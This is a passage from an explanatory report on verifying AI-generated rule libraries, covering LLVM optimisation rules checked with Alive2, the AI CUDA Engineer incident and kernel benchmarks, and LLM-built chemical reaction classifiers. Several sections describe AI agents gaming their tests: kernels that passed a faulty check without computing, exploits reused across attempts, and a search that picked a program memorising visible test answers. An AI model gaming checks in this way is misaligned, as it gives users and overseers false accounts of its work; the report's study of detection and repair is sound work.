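The test requires every trusted rule to be sound. If the trusted rules could collapse the e-graph by merging unequal expressions, the test might accept any candidate. The developers therefore removed 13 arithmetic rules that fail when a divisor is zero, although they had used the same rules safely elsewhere by excluding undefined expressions.

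The test rejects a sound candidate if its proof needs a fact that the trusted rules lack, or if the proof is too long for the limits on time and size. Removing the 13 division rules adds to these losses, since some proofs would have to cancel a fraction. The sound rules among the rejects are hard to count, because the same difficulty that rules out a solver makes them hard to identify. The models' rules did worse than guided search in trigonometry but better in exponentials, so the strictness of the test can't fully explain either result.

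The soundness test admits only rules that can be derived from the full trusted set. To avoid a conflict with this test, the developers had the earlier pruning step delete only rules that can be derived from arithmetic alone. The formula for sin(a + b), for example, survives the pruning and passes the test because it follows from the full trusted set but not from arithmetic alone.

Such a rule adds no new truths, but it provides a shortcut, which matters because an optimiser usually hits its limits before it completes a long derivation. When the developers removed a similar group of shortcuts from the rules they had given Herbie, its accuracy dropped significantly, even though the remaining rules implied the same equalities.

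### Alive2 and the LLVM compiler

Most compilers in daily use still overwrite expressions. LLVM, an open-source framework that compiles C, C++, Rust and other languages, has tens of thousands of lines of code for peephole optimisations, which are rewrite rules for short sequences of instructions. One such rule removes the first step from code that replaces any number below 1 with 1, doubles the number, and then replaces any result below 16 with 16. The first step is unnecessary because any number it changes ends up as 16 with or without it.

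A wrong rule in LLVM can affect many programs, although it cannot merge everything. One recent patch changed the compiled form of 3,055 files in 93 of the 240 projects that LLVM's developers use for comparison. An error in a rule that affects that many files could introduce faults into software whose source code is correct.

In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) present a tool that uses a solver to check LLVM's optimisations. It compares a function before and after optimisation, and either proves the change correct or shows inputs for which it goes wrong (Lopes and Regehr, *Alive2 Part 1*). The developers ran it on LLVM's own unit tests and found 47 new bugs. The solver still relies on people to define what counts as correct, and the work also led to eight corrections to LLVM's language reference, the document that defines what its instructions mean.

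Alive2 checks for refinement, which is looser than equality. If the original program has undefined behaviour on an input, meaning that the language allows any outcome, the optimised program may do anything on that input. On all other inputs, it must give a result that the original allows and must not introduce undefined behaviour.

A refinement may be valid in only one direction. In LLVM, division by zero is undefined, so an optimiser may replace x/x with 1, but not 1 with x/x, because that would introduce a possible division by zero. An e-graph merge works in both directions, so a rule that is harmless in LLVM can be disastrous in an e-graph.

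Alive2's proofs have limits:

- It examines loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it can miss an error that appears later. This matters little for most peephole optimisations, which contain no loops.
- It cannot handle every LLVM feature and sometimes runs out of time, in which case it gives no verdict.
- As Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model*, explain, this method verifies an optimisation for one particular input program, not for all programs.

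The last limit matters most for a rule library. A proof that one piece of code can replace another does not show that the general rule behind the change is sound.

### Filtering a model's proposals with Alive2

*LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used Alive2 to check an LLM's suggestions for optimisations that LLVM misses. The system took code from well-known projects, such as Linux and OpenSSL, after LLVM had optimised it. It then cut the code into short sequences and removed 8.7 million duplicates, which left more than 800,000 sequences.

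The model receives one sequence at a time and proposes a better version. LLVM's optimiser checks the proposal's syntax and tidies it up. LPO then estimates whether the new version is more efficient and drops it if it is clearly worse or identical to the original. Alive2 runs last because it is the slowest check. If the syntax is wrong or Alive2 finds an input on which the two versions behave differently, LPO sends the error or the input back to the model, which may try once more.

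The second attempt helps considerably. On 25 missed optimisations that people had already reported, the best model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0, found an average of 15.6 per run with this feedback and 10.4 without it. It found 21 at least once over five runs, so it missed some in one run that it caught in another.

Over eleven months, LPO found 62 new candidates that the researchers reported to LLVM. By publication, LLVM's developers had confirmed 28 and fixed another 13. Four were duplicates, and 14 were awaiting confirmation. The remaining three were correct but unwanted: another part of the compiler already handled one, one would have blocked more valuable optimisations, and one was too specialised to be worth adding.

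Alive2 checks only whether a rule is correct, so a rule that passes may still be useless. The 13 fixes did not noticeably speed up programs. Xu and colleagues tested the patches most likely to matter on a standard set of programs, and every difference was within 2%, about the size of the measurement noise. They suspect that LLVM is too mature for a few small rules to help, since a full year of its development made no significant difference on the same programs.

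LPO also found a bug in Alive2. As with Lean's kernels, an agent that submits thousands of unusual cases tests the checker as well as the rules. As a further safeguard, LPO never changed the compiler. LLVM's maintainers still had to turn each example into a rule, write the code and review its effects.

### From one proved example to a rule

A proved result can become wrong when an example is turned into a general rule. One optimisation, for instance, replaces the test (16 AND (2 << x)) ≠ 0 with x = 3. AND compares two numbers bit by bit, and the test succeeds only when shifting 2 left by x places gives 16. In this form, the optimisation helps only programs that contain exactly those two constants.

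*Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes LPG, a system that uses an LLM to propose general versions of an optimisation and checks each proposal with Alive2. In one example, LPG replaced the constants 16 and 2 with any two powers of two. The answer is then the number of zeros at the end of the first constant in binary minus the number at the end of the second. For 16 and 2, this gives 4 − 1 = 3. For the same example, Hydra, an older tool that does not use LLMs, found a rule that works only when one constant is eight times the other.

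LPG next tries to replace whole parts of an expression. Suppose a rule for 8-bit signed numbers changes −(x AND 127) < 0 into (x AND 127) ≠ 0. The part in brackets is always between 0 and 127, so LPG can replace it with a variable V limited to that range. Without that limit, the rule would be wrong, because when V is −1, −V < 0 is false but V ≠ 0 is true. The rule a/a = 1 is wrong in the same way if it omits the condition that a ≠ 0.

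LPG also tries to remove or loosen conditions, and keeps a change only if the rule still passes. Its final step extends the rule to numbers of other sizes. Alive2 needs a fixed size, such as 8 or 32 bits, so LPG tests each size up to 64 bits separately. If the rule passes at only some sizes, the model proposes a condition on the size.

Testing rules at each size is justified. Enumo's developers inferred rules for 4-bit numbers and checked them again at larger sizes. The solver confirmed 230 of them for 8-bit numbers but only 210 for 128-bit numbers. Similarly, LPG's checks up to 64 bits don't prove that a rule holds for the 128-bit numbers that some LLVM programs use.

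Verification is also weaker when Alive2 times out. LPG then halves the size of the numbers and tries again, until Alive2 reaches a result or the numbers can't shrink further. A rule that passes only this way has been proved only for the smaller numbers, so its correctness for larger ones is extrapolated. That is sensible for suggestions that a person will review, but an unattended agent should record which rules were proved only at a reduced size.

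LPG generalised 90 of 102 optimisations. Of the 81 that involved only whole numbers, LPG generalised 74 and Hydra 35. LPG failed more often on floating-point numbers, the computer's approximation of decimals, where it missed 4 of 16. Floating-point numbers have features such as a negative zero, so rules that look obvious in school algebra often fail for them.

### When agents write the rule into the compiler

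Someone still has to add the general rule to LLVM's code, and PeepholeBench tests whether agents can do this. Xu, Zhou and colleagues built it from 19 optimisations that LLVM's developers had already added (*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, 2026). Each agent received the code from before the fix, the original problem report and parts of LLVM's guide for contributors. Four models each attempted every task three times.

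They first ran the tests that came with the human fix. They then varied those tests automatically, for example by changing constants or number sizes, to produce up to 1,000 new cases per task. Alive2 checked whether the patched compiler's output was correct on these cases, and another tool estimated how long that output would take to run. The table gives the percentage of each model's 57 runs that met each standard.

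| Model | Compiles | Passes LLVM's tests | Correct and no costlier than the original code | Also no costlier than the human version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 25 | 68 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 28 | 47 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 19 | 63 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98 | 18 | 54 | 19 |

Stronger models have since replaced all four, so the absolute numbers are probably out of date. The gaps between the columns matter more because they reflect the tests as well as the models.

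Gemini's patches passed LLVM's tests in 16 runs, but at least five of those 16 patches failed the wider check of correctness and efficiency. In one task, the rule combines two comparisons, so that "x < 0.01 or x < 1.99" becomes "x < 1.99". If another part of the program still needs the second comparison, the human-written version reuses it, while Claude's version computes it again, which wastes time. LLVM's tests contained no case that would reveal this.

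The tests also rejected good patches because they compare the optimised code with an expected text. One task involved adding up eight copies of a single bit and keeping only the last binary digit of the sum, which is always 0. Some agents' patches returned 0 directly, but the expected text contained a longer calculation that gives the same answer. The researchers proposed a change to LLVM based on the agents' version, and LLVM's developers accepted it.

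The third numerical column in the table should be read with care, because a patch that does almost nothing can easily leave the code correct and no less efficient than before. The most common fault was an overly narrow rule. Across the varied tests, Claude's patches gave acceptable results in 98.5% of cases, about the same as the human patches, but improved the code in only 9.0%, compared with 16.4% for the human ones. Gemini's patches matched the human ones on improvements, at 16.5%, but were slightly less reliable. An agent judged only on errors can score well by proposing narrow rules that seldom improve the code.

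GPT-5.4 mini's patches contained incorrect transformations in seven of the 19 tasks, GPT-5.4's in five and Gemini's in four. Xu and colleagues found none in Claude's patches or the human ones. A typical cause was a missing condition. For example, one rule replaces an unsigned comparison with a signed one, which is safe only if both numbers have the same sign. Without that condition, comparing −1 with 1 gives the opposite result, because an unsigned comparison treats −1 as a very large number.

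Other patches failed only in combination with existing rules. In one case, an agent's rule changed (y + a) + 8148 into y + (a + 8148), and an older rule changed it back. Both rules preserve the result, so both would pass Alive2. But an optimiser that overwrites expressions can switch between the two forms forever, hanging the compiler. An e-graph would instead keep both forms in the same equivalence class.

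Checking each rule separately is therefore not enough, even with a solver. The whole library also has to run on varied programs, with correctness and performance measured independently of the tests the agent could see. Unlike the agents in PeepholeBench, an optimiser that searches for the highest score is rewarded for finding gaps in its tests, and the AI CUDA Engineer found one.

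## The AI CUDA Engineer: an archive of kernels accepted by a faulty test

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Programmers call these programs kernels, a term unrelated to the kernels that check Lean proofs. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing GPU kernels. Few people can write fast kernels, so most rely on PyTorch, a library with ready-made code for common neural network operations.

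A stored kernel works like a rule for which code to run whenever a program needs a particular operation. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of 250 operations, and more than 50 times faster for a few. Four days later, Sakana apologised because its test had accepted kernels that it should have rejected.

### From PyTorch code to an archive

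The 250 operations came from KernelBench, a benchmark built at Stanford. Level 1 contains single operations such as matrix multiplication, level 2 contains short chains of operations, and level 3 contains whole networks. Each task comes with a reference implementation in PyTorch. A kernel counted as correct if its output matched the reference's within a small tolerance on random inputs. Its speedup was the reference's running time divided by the kernel's.

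The system worked in four stages:

1. An LLM rewrote the PyTorch code as a plain function that takes all its parameters as inputs.
2. An LLM translated the function into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel failed to compile or gave wrong numbers, the LLM received a summary of the error and tried again.
3. An evolutionary search made the kernel faster. In each round, a group of LLMs saw up to five earlier kernels that had passed the test, ordered from slowest to fastest, and proposed four new ones.
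4. The system kept its kernels in an "innovation archive". For a new operation, it looked up the most similar stored operations and put their kernels into the prompt as examples.

Retrieving examples from the archive helped the system translate six of the 15 operations it had previously failed to translate. Three of the six matched PyTorch's speed, and the other three ran at 1% to 3% of that speed.

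Sakana published the archive as a "verified" dataset and suggested using it to train other models. It holds 30,615 kernels, of which the report counts 17,481 as correct and 8,690 as faster than PyTorch. The count of correct kernels may contain a clerical error. In the report's table, the numbers of failed kernels for levels 1 and 2 add up to the number listed as incorrect, but for level 3 they add up to 3,271, which is listed as the number correct. If someone swapped the correct and incorrect entries for level 3, the report's total should be 16,459.

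### Four days in February

Sakana had published the kernels, so anyone could inspect them. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some and found that these kernels had bypassed the correctness check. Other outsiders could not reproduce the speedups.

By 24 February Sakana had issued a statement, which Halfacree (2025) quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company acknowledged a flaw in its evaluation code and said that the search had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Some kernels had passed without doing the computation. Sakana apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper. It knew of the risk before the release because it had thrown out some early results for a similar reason.

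Outsiders had also identified some of the bad tasks beforehand. METR, which evaluates AI models, published its own study of kernel writing on 14 February. METR filtered out 43 KernelBench tasks for quality reasons, according to *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update of the benchmark. Lange, Prasad and colleagues cite METR's study but ran all 250 tasks.

The web page that carried Sakana's original announcement now shows only the abstract of the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench.

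### Wrong answers, wrong timings and badly posed tasks

A speedup can be misleading because the kernel's output is wrong, the timing is wrong, or the task itself was poor, and each fault needs a different fix.

Because of a flaw in Sakana's evaluation code, the correctness test passed kernels that did not compute the intended operation. A better test can catch such kernels.

A kernel's timing can be misleading even when its output is correct. The Stanford lab found that dozens of KernelBench tasks finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could exceed the computation time. Suppose starting takes 10 microseconds, and a new kernel cuts the computation from 2 microseconds to 1. The measured speedup is 12/11, or about 1.09, although the new kernel computes twice as fast. An error in the other direction would overstate the speedup of a poor kernel.

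A badly posed task is harder to fix because the kernel may be correct and the timing accurate. One of Sakana's headline results, a reported 84-fold speedup, was for a chain of operations that included softmax. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. In this task the list had only one entry, so its share was always 1, whatever the earlier steps computed. A kernel that leaves out those steps gives the right answer on every input. A proof checker would accept it too, just as Lean accepts a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers no cases.

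The task with the highest headline speedup, 112x straight after translation, has the same fault. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) excluded the task from its tests because the task's reference always outputs zero.

In other tasks the reference code is needlessly slow. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only scales each row of the other matrix by one number, but KernelBench's PyTorch code did not use this shortcut. Lange, Sun and colleagues show a kernel that does, and it runs 51 times faster. The kernel does compute the product, but a programmer could probably get most of the gain by rewriting the PyTorch code.

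### Why a search magnifies a small flaw

Checking a random sample of kernels gives an estimate of the share of wrong ones in the archive. That share is probably higher among the kernels selected by a search for speed, because the search picks the fastest kernel for each task, and a kernel that skips the work is likely to be very fast.

The archive holds about 122 kernels per task. Suppose that one kernel in 100 passes falsely and reports a speedup of 50, while honest kernels never exceed 3. The chance that a task has at least one false kernel is

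1 − 0.99¹²² ≈ 0.71

Whenever there is one, it ranks first. So about 71% of the headline results would be false, even though 99% of the kernels are sound. (Ordinary timing noise also inflates the best of many measurements, a problem that returns with Pythia.)

Sakana's system also used the fastest kernels that passed the test as examples for the next round, so a kernel that passed wrongly could influence later proposals.

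Both effects appear in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), which tested agents on 59 KernelBench tasks with 40 attempts each. An LLM reviewed the code of every attempt and separated new exploits from those carried over from an earlier attempt. Carried-over exploits were notably more common with stronger models, which did not go back to legitimate methods after finding a shortcut.

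For one agent, based on GPT-5.2, the review and two automatic checks excluded 306 attempts, about 13% of the total. Including them would have raised the average speedup from 2.85 to 5.34. Some of the excluded attempts were valid code that only called existing library routines, which the experiment was not meant to measure, but most of this inflation came from exploits.

A search can also discard a genuine solution. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write whole programs against visible tests, then ran held-out tests on the results. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search followed its instructions to keep the highest score and selected a different program, which stored the answers to the visible tests and scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the held-out ones.

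### How wrong kernels can spread

The first route is retrieval within the system. If an LLM copies a shortcut from a stored example, the new kernel may pass the same faulty test and also enter the archive. Like Rule D in the invoice library, it would stay there even after someone repaired the original fault.

The second route is the public dataset, because a model trained on it could learn the shortcuts along with the good techniques. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which cheating in 1% of the training examples was enough to cause widespread cheating in later training. That experiment did not use Sakana's archive, but it suggests that even a low error rate in training data can do harm.

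At least one large project, *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has reused the archive. It drew on 11,911 entries for a collection of kernels for AMD's GPUs, which the researchers then used to train a small language model. An agent used the CUDA kernels as starting points for versions in Triton, another GPU language. The researchers ran each version on AMD hardware against the PyTorch reference, with added input shapes and number formats, rather than relying on Sakana's "verified" label.

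This defends well against kernels that falsely passed Sakana's test, but less well against badly posed tasks, because the references also came from the archive, and a reference that always outputs zero will do so on an AMD chip too. Liu and colleagues filtered for valid tasks, but they kept no uniform record of what they rejected, and some published entries have empty verification fields. Someone who later finds a bad task in the archive may therefore struggle to work out what else it affected.

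*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* re-examined part of the archive for a comparison. For each of the 59 tasks, an LLM reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct. If it found an exploit, or code that only called PyTorch routines, it moved on to the next fastest. This order makes sense because false kernels tend to rank among the fastest. But the researchers did not run the kernels and used Sakana's speedup figures, so the review could have missed a false timing.

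The archive includes the PyTorch reference for each kernel, so anyone can investigate further, and the dataset is much easier to repair than a list of kernels alone would be.

### Repairing the tasks and the tests

Lange, Sun and colleagues began with the tasks. They flagged a task if any of the following held:

- The outputs were all close to zero, so rounding errors could hide a wrong answer.
- The outputs barely varied between runs with different random values.
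- The outputs were uniform along a whole dimension.
- Changing the input hardly changed the output.
- The reference was inefficient or did redundant work.

Nearly 90 of the 200 tasks in levels 1 and 2 failed at least one of these tests, including all the headline tasks described above. The researchers' improved agent achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on all 200 tasks, but 1.49x without the flagged ones. The flagged tasks therefore accounted for more than three quarters of the apparent gain.

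Most of those tasks failed only the last test, which the researchers ran using an LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A different judge might have applied a different standard, as the Stanford lab did in KernelBench v0.1. It kept some of the odd tasks because real programs contain similar code, repaired others, and replaced only those it could not fix.

**Varied inputs and conditions.** The original KernelBench tested each kernel on one input shape, while robust-kbench requires correct answers for several shapes and several sets of starting values. It also covers the backward pass, the calculation a network needs during training. Under these conditions, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, which is much more believable than 50 or 100 times.

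A kernel that is correct for every shape may be fast only for the one used in the search. When Lange, Sun and colleagues timed their kernels on new shapes, those for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while a kernel for a more complex network block kept it. Testing speed therefore requires held-out data, just as testing correctness does.

KernelBench v0.1 can draw test inputs from several distributions if users turn this option on. It also uses larger inputs, so the time taken to start a kernel no longer dominates the measured runtime. With these inputs, the runtime of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

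**Plausibility limits.** A GPU's maximum speed sets a minimum time for each task. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. An NVIDIA H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion of these a second in a common number format, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, so the computation sets the limit. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, either it skipped some of the work or the timing is wrong.

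This check is easy to run and needs no knowledge of the exploit, but it catches only extreme cases. If an honest kernel takes 0.25 milliseconds, one that exploits the test and takes 0.15 milliseconds looks excellent and stays within the limit. The study of 59 tasks used a similar check and found that it rarely flagged a kernel, because most of the exploits were not fast enough to break the limit.

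**Screening by models.** Testing a kernel on a GPU takes a minute or more, so Lange, Sun and colleagues had LLMs screen the proposals first. One LLM checked for compilation errors, one for memory errors and one for wrong numerical results. They were 82%, 80% and 73% accurate, respectively, on sets of only 30 kernels each. The team then tested the four highest-rated of every eight proposals on the GPU. The share of valid kernels among those tested rose from 55–70% to 80–85%.

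Most of that improvement seems to have come from spotting code that would not compile, which the GPU test would have caught anyway. The screening saved time but did not make the final test stricter. The screening would also be a poor final test itself. If its 73% accuracy is the same for good and bad kernels, a pass multiplies the odds that a kernel's numbers are right by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, compared with 9.5 for the checker in the earlier example of 10,000 candidates.

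The Stanford lab still advises people to inspect high-scoring kernels by hand, since new exploits keep appearing after it has blocked the known ones.

### When a better score brings no real gain

All these repairs improve the test that the agent can see. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, the SpecBench team also measured how often a gain on such a test carries over to realistic use. The paper covers 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench and 10 programming puzzles, such as scheduling and packing, from ALE-Bench.

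For kernels, the researchers showed the agent the speedup of the single operation, then put the finished kernel into complete neural networks and measured how fast the networks trained. For the puzzles, they showed the agent its score on a limited set of cases and held back the full set. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each ran three times per task, for 100 steps each time.

In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the puzzle runs, the visible score improved but the held-out score did not. Longer searches widened the gap between the share of kernel tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The early steps probably found most of the real improvements, and later steps increasingly found changes that improved only the visible score.

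The researchers call every such case reward hacking, which is too broad. If an operation takes 1% of a network's training time, a kernel that exploits no flaw and doubles the operation's speed shortens training by only 0.5%, which measurement noise could easily hide. The 73.8% is therefore better evidence that the visible score is a poor guide than that agents exploited flaws in three runs out of four. Still, either problem may be reason enough not to store a kernel.

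The study also tested a remedy called retrospection, in which the model periodically reviewed the history of its search and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it decided it was, later prompts included a warning. The table shows the percentage of runs with a visible gain but no real gain.

| When the model reviewed its search | Kernel tasks | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
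| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each improvement in the score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Some of the variation is probably chance, since it would be strange if reviews helped at 15% but not at 10% or 20%. Reviewing each improvement gave the best result for kernels and the worst for puzzles. Retrospection left the visible score unchanged, and the search still selected by that score, which may explain why a warning had no reliable effect.

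Showing agents more tests does not always help either. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features, as the held-out tests did. The gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 to 9 points for a database program but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. Better tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but the earlier tests did not require it.

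### Kernel agents in 2026

False kernels are still common. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures kernels against hardware limits, used checks during the run and an LLM's analysis of the code to reject 589 submissions from agents, or 14.5% of the total.

KernelBench-Verified shows how much the choice of test and baseline still matters. Zhang and colleagues had seven models write kernels, with five independent tries per task and no search. Under the usual KernelBench rules, the best model, GPT-5.5, achieved an average speedup of 1.43. The researchers then ran PyTorch with a standard setting that speeds up matrix multiplication, and tested each kernel on three extra versions of the input, with the numbers tripled, divided by 100 or reversed in sign. GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch.

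For single operations, the extra inputs cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline cut it further to 0.90. For chains of operations, the faster baseline alone cut it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs cut it by only another 0.03. Much of the reported progress on chains therefore came from comparing correct kernels with an unfairly slow baseline. No correctness test would have revealed this.

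Despite the average, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 52% of the single operations and 65% of the chains. Stronger models have come out since, and the filtered speedup of 2.85 in the study of 59 tasks suggests that agents that search do better than single attempts. So kernel agents can produce useful code, but a user needs to know which kernels are useful.

It is less clear whether stronger models make the problem better or worse. In SpecBench, the gap between visible and held-out scores was smaller for more capable models, but in the study of 59 tasks, more capable models produced more exploits, including some that weaker models seemed unable to produce.

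Telling an agent not to exploit the test is not enough. When the same study repeated its experiments on GPT-5-mini with explicit instructions not to do so, the number of exploits fell for two versions of the agent, from 9 to 1 and from 35 to 19, but rose for the other two, from 3 to 11 and from 50 to 95. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of agents that improve their own work, includes such instructions in its prompts but relies for enforcement on a program that inspects each kernel's code before compiling it, and on keeping the reference's results where the kernel cannot access them.

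These safeguards are practical because anyone can rerun a PyTorch reference on new inputs within seconds. A new test of a chemical reaction rule can require a laboratory experiment.

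## Reaction rules in chemistry: 14,073 classes and how they were checked

A program can check a rule that only describes past reactions against chemists' records, without a new experiment. In July 2026 a team at EPFL, a Swiss university in Lausanne, presented ReactionClassifier, a library of rules for classifying reactions by type. LLM agents sorted reactions from US patents into classes and wrote the rules, expanding a starting list of 68 classes to 14,073 with almost no human help.

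Chemists use such classes to search their records, and planning programs use reaction rules to work backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients. People have written most of these rules by hand. NameRXN, a leading commercial classifier, relies on a rule base that experts have extended for over a decade. NextMove Software's *NameRxn* explains the classifier's three-part codes. For example, 3.5.3 is the Negishi coupling, which belongs to 3.5 (palladium-catalysed carbon–carbon bond formation) and 3 (carbon–carbon bond formation in general).

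A computer can check only part of this work. It can apply a rule to the starting materials and compare the result with the product in the patent. But the patent data contain no class labels, so the agents had to supply them, and most of the quality measures compare the system with those same labels.

### From one reaction to a rule

When acetyl chloride meets methylamine, the two form an amide. Acetyl chloride contains a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to chlorine. The nitrogen of methylamine takes the chlorine's place, and the chlorine leaves with one of the nitrogen's hydrogens:

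C(=O)–Cl + H–N → C(=O)–N + H–Cl

The rest of both molecules stays the same. Other acid chlorides and amines undergo the same change, and all these reactions belong to one class. SMIRKS, a notation for such changes, numbers the atoms so that a program can track where each one ends up.

Small differences in notation can change which molecules a rule matches. Daylight's *SMIRKS*, the manual from the company that developed the notation, uses this reaction as an example. The first version of the rule lists both hydrogens on the nitrogen as separate atoms, so it matches methylamine, which has two. Another version abbreviates the nitrogen as NH, which matches only amines whose nitrogen has exactly one hydrogen and therefore excludes methylamine.

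A rule can also match atoms it shouldn't. The EPFL team applied its rules with the software RDKit. *Specifying what changes in a reaction* (2025), a blog post about RDKit, explains that a pattern matches atoms regardless of any property it doesn't specify. In the post's example, the pattern N matches both nitrogens in a molecule, although one is positively charged and has no hydrogen to lose. The pattern needs a condition that excludes this nitrogen, just as the rule a/a = 1 needs the condition that a isn't zero.

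Daylight also points out that a rule need not represent a real reaction. It can describe any change to the drawing of a molecule, and it may leave out nearby groups that would slow the reaction. This matters little when the rule only names a reaction that someone has already run, but a planning program that applied the same rule to new molecules could propose a step that fails in the laboratory.

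### Five agents and a growing taxonomy

The EPFL team started with about 1.8 million reactions from patents published between 1976 and 2016. Software extracted a template from each reaction. A template is a pattern containing the atoms that change and some of their surroundings. The team kept templates that occurred at least three times, which left 860,675 reactions and 42,125 templates.

The agents, all of them Gemini models from Google, then labelled one template at a time, looking at up to five of its reactions:

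1. The hierarchy agent chooses one of the 68 starting classes, which form the second tier of the taxonomy. The first tier consists of nine broad groups, such as oxidations and reductions.
2. The detailed agent sees only the chosen branch and looks for the most specific class that fits. The third and fourth tiers describe what changes in the molecules, while deeper ones describe reagents and conditions.
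3. The verifier checks the result without seeing the detailed agent's reasoning. It can accept the class, ask for a new one, or exclude the template if even the broad group is wrong.
4. The generator proposes a new class when the verifier asks for one.
5. The aggregator merges proposals that describe the same reaction, assigns codes and adds the new classes to the taxonomy.

Hiding the detailed agent's reasoning from the verifier makes the verifier less likely to repeat that agent's mistakes. But both agents are models from the same company, so they may still make the same errors.

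The generator may add classes but not alter existing ones, and it cannot change the first two tiers. If a proposal gives an existing code a new name, the program rejects it and marks the affected reactions for a person to resolve. This keeps the meaning of stored labels stable, which is a useful guardrail for any shared library, but it also preserves early mistakes. The final taxonomy lists 19 groups in the first tier and 106 in the second, so either the ban on changing these tiers was not enforced everywhere or the team counted the two versions differently.

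The agents can use new classes immediately. This prevents many duplicates, but if a class is poorly defined, the agents can later assign reactions to it that don't belong there. Some duplicates remain, probably because the aggregator only compares proposals within one second-tier branch. For example, the Mannich reaction appears as both 1.2.6 and 3.11.3, and decarboxylation as both 5.1.13 and 8.7.8. For its evaluation, the team merged 16 pairs of equivalent classes by hand.

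### What the large numbers count

The project reports several impressive counts, and they are easy to confuse.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 68 | Second-tier classes at the start |
| 14,073 | Class labels at the end, across all tiers |
| 4,964 | General rules that the LLM wrote |
| 44,449 | Exact templates that the finished classifier can use |
| 179,495 | Reactions that the agents examined |
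| 860,675 | Reactions that received a label through their template |
| 665,901 | Reactions left for writing and testing the general rules after further filtering |

The figure of 68 comes from a two-tier taxonomy, while the 14,073 comes from one with seven tiers. The agents' working list already had about 2,000 entries at the start of the run, so it grew about sevenfold. Of the final 14,073 labels, the agents assigned 12,650 to at least one template.

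The LLM wrote the 4,964 general rules in SMIRKS, and they cover 3,754 classes. One general rule can replace several exact templates, for example by accepting chlorine, bromine or iodine where each would otherwise need its own template.

The agents examined only about a fifth of the 860,675 reactions, and the others inherited the label of their template. On average, a template covers about 20 reactions in the full set and at least 16 in the smaller set of 665,901, so mislabelling one template produces about 20 wrong labels. If the agents mislabelled 1% of the templates, around 8,600 reactions would have the wrong class.

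Labelling by template is still sensible, because reactions with the same template undergo the same core change and five examples give the LLM more information than one. The method is riskier in the deepest tiers, because reactions that share a template can use different reagents. A label that names the reagent may be right for the five examples but wrong for other reactions with that template.

The team also reports that 99.97% of templates have a single class across all their labelled reactions. The agents labelled each template once and copied the result to its reactions, so this consistency would be expected even if the labels were wrong.

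### Testing a rule against other classes

The team split each class's reactions into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The LLM received the most common templates in a class, with a worked example for each, and wrote one or more general rules. A program then applied the rules to the examples. If the rules together reproduced the recorded product for half of the examples or fewer, the LLM received the failures and tried again, up to three times.

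The program then ran each rule on the training reactions of every other class. If a rule for class A produces the right product for a reaction that the agents labelled B, the developers call this a false positive. This report calls it a "misfire" to avoid confusion with a wrong verdict by a checker. The LLM received up to 20 misfires and up to ten reactions that the rule still had to match, and had up to three rounds to narrow the rule.

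Narrowing a rule can go too far, so the program restored the original if the new rule matched less than 80% of what the original had matched. This protects useful rules, but it also lets a rule with known misfires stay in the library.

The comparison with the recorded product also leaves out how atoms are arranged in space, because patents encode some arrangements inconsistently and a classifier can usually work without them. This would be a serious gap in planning a synthesis, since a drug and its mirror image can have different effects.

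The test for misfires also depends on the labels. Suppose the agents label 20 amide formations as ester formations. The amide rule correctly reproduces their products, so the program counts 20 misfires and prompts the LLM to narrow a correct rule. The LLM may also receive some of these reactions as examples of ester formation. A wrong label can therefore damage the rules of both classes while making them agree better with that label.

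### When the order of the rules decides the answer

Several rules often match the same reaction. The simpler of the classifier's two modes tries the 4,964 general rules in a fixed order and returns the class of the first one that reproduces the product.

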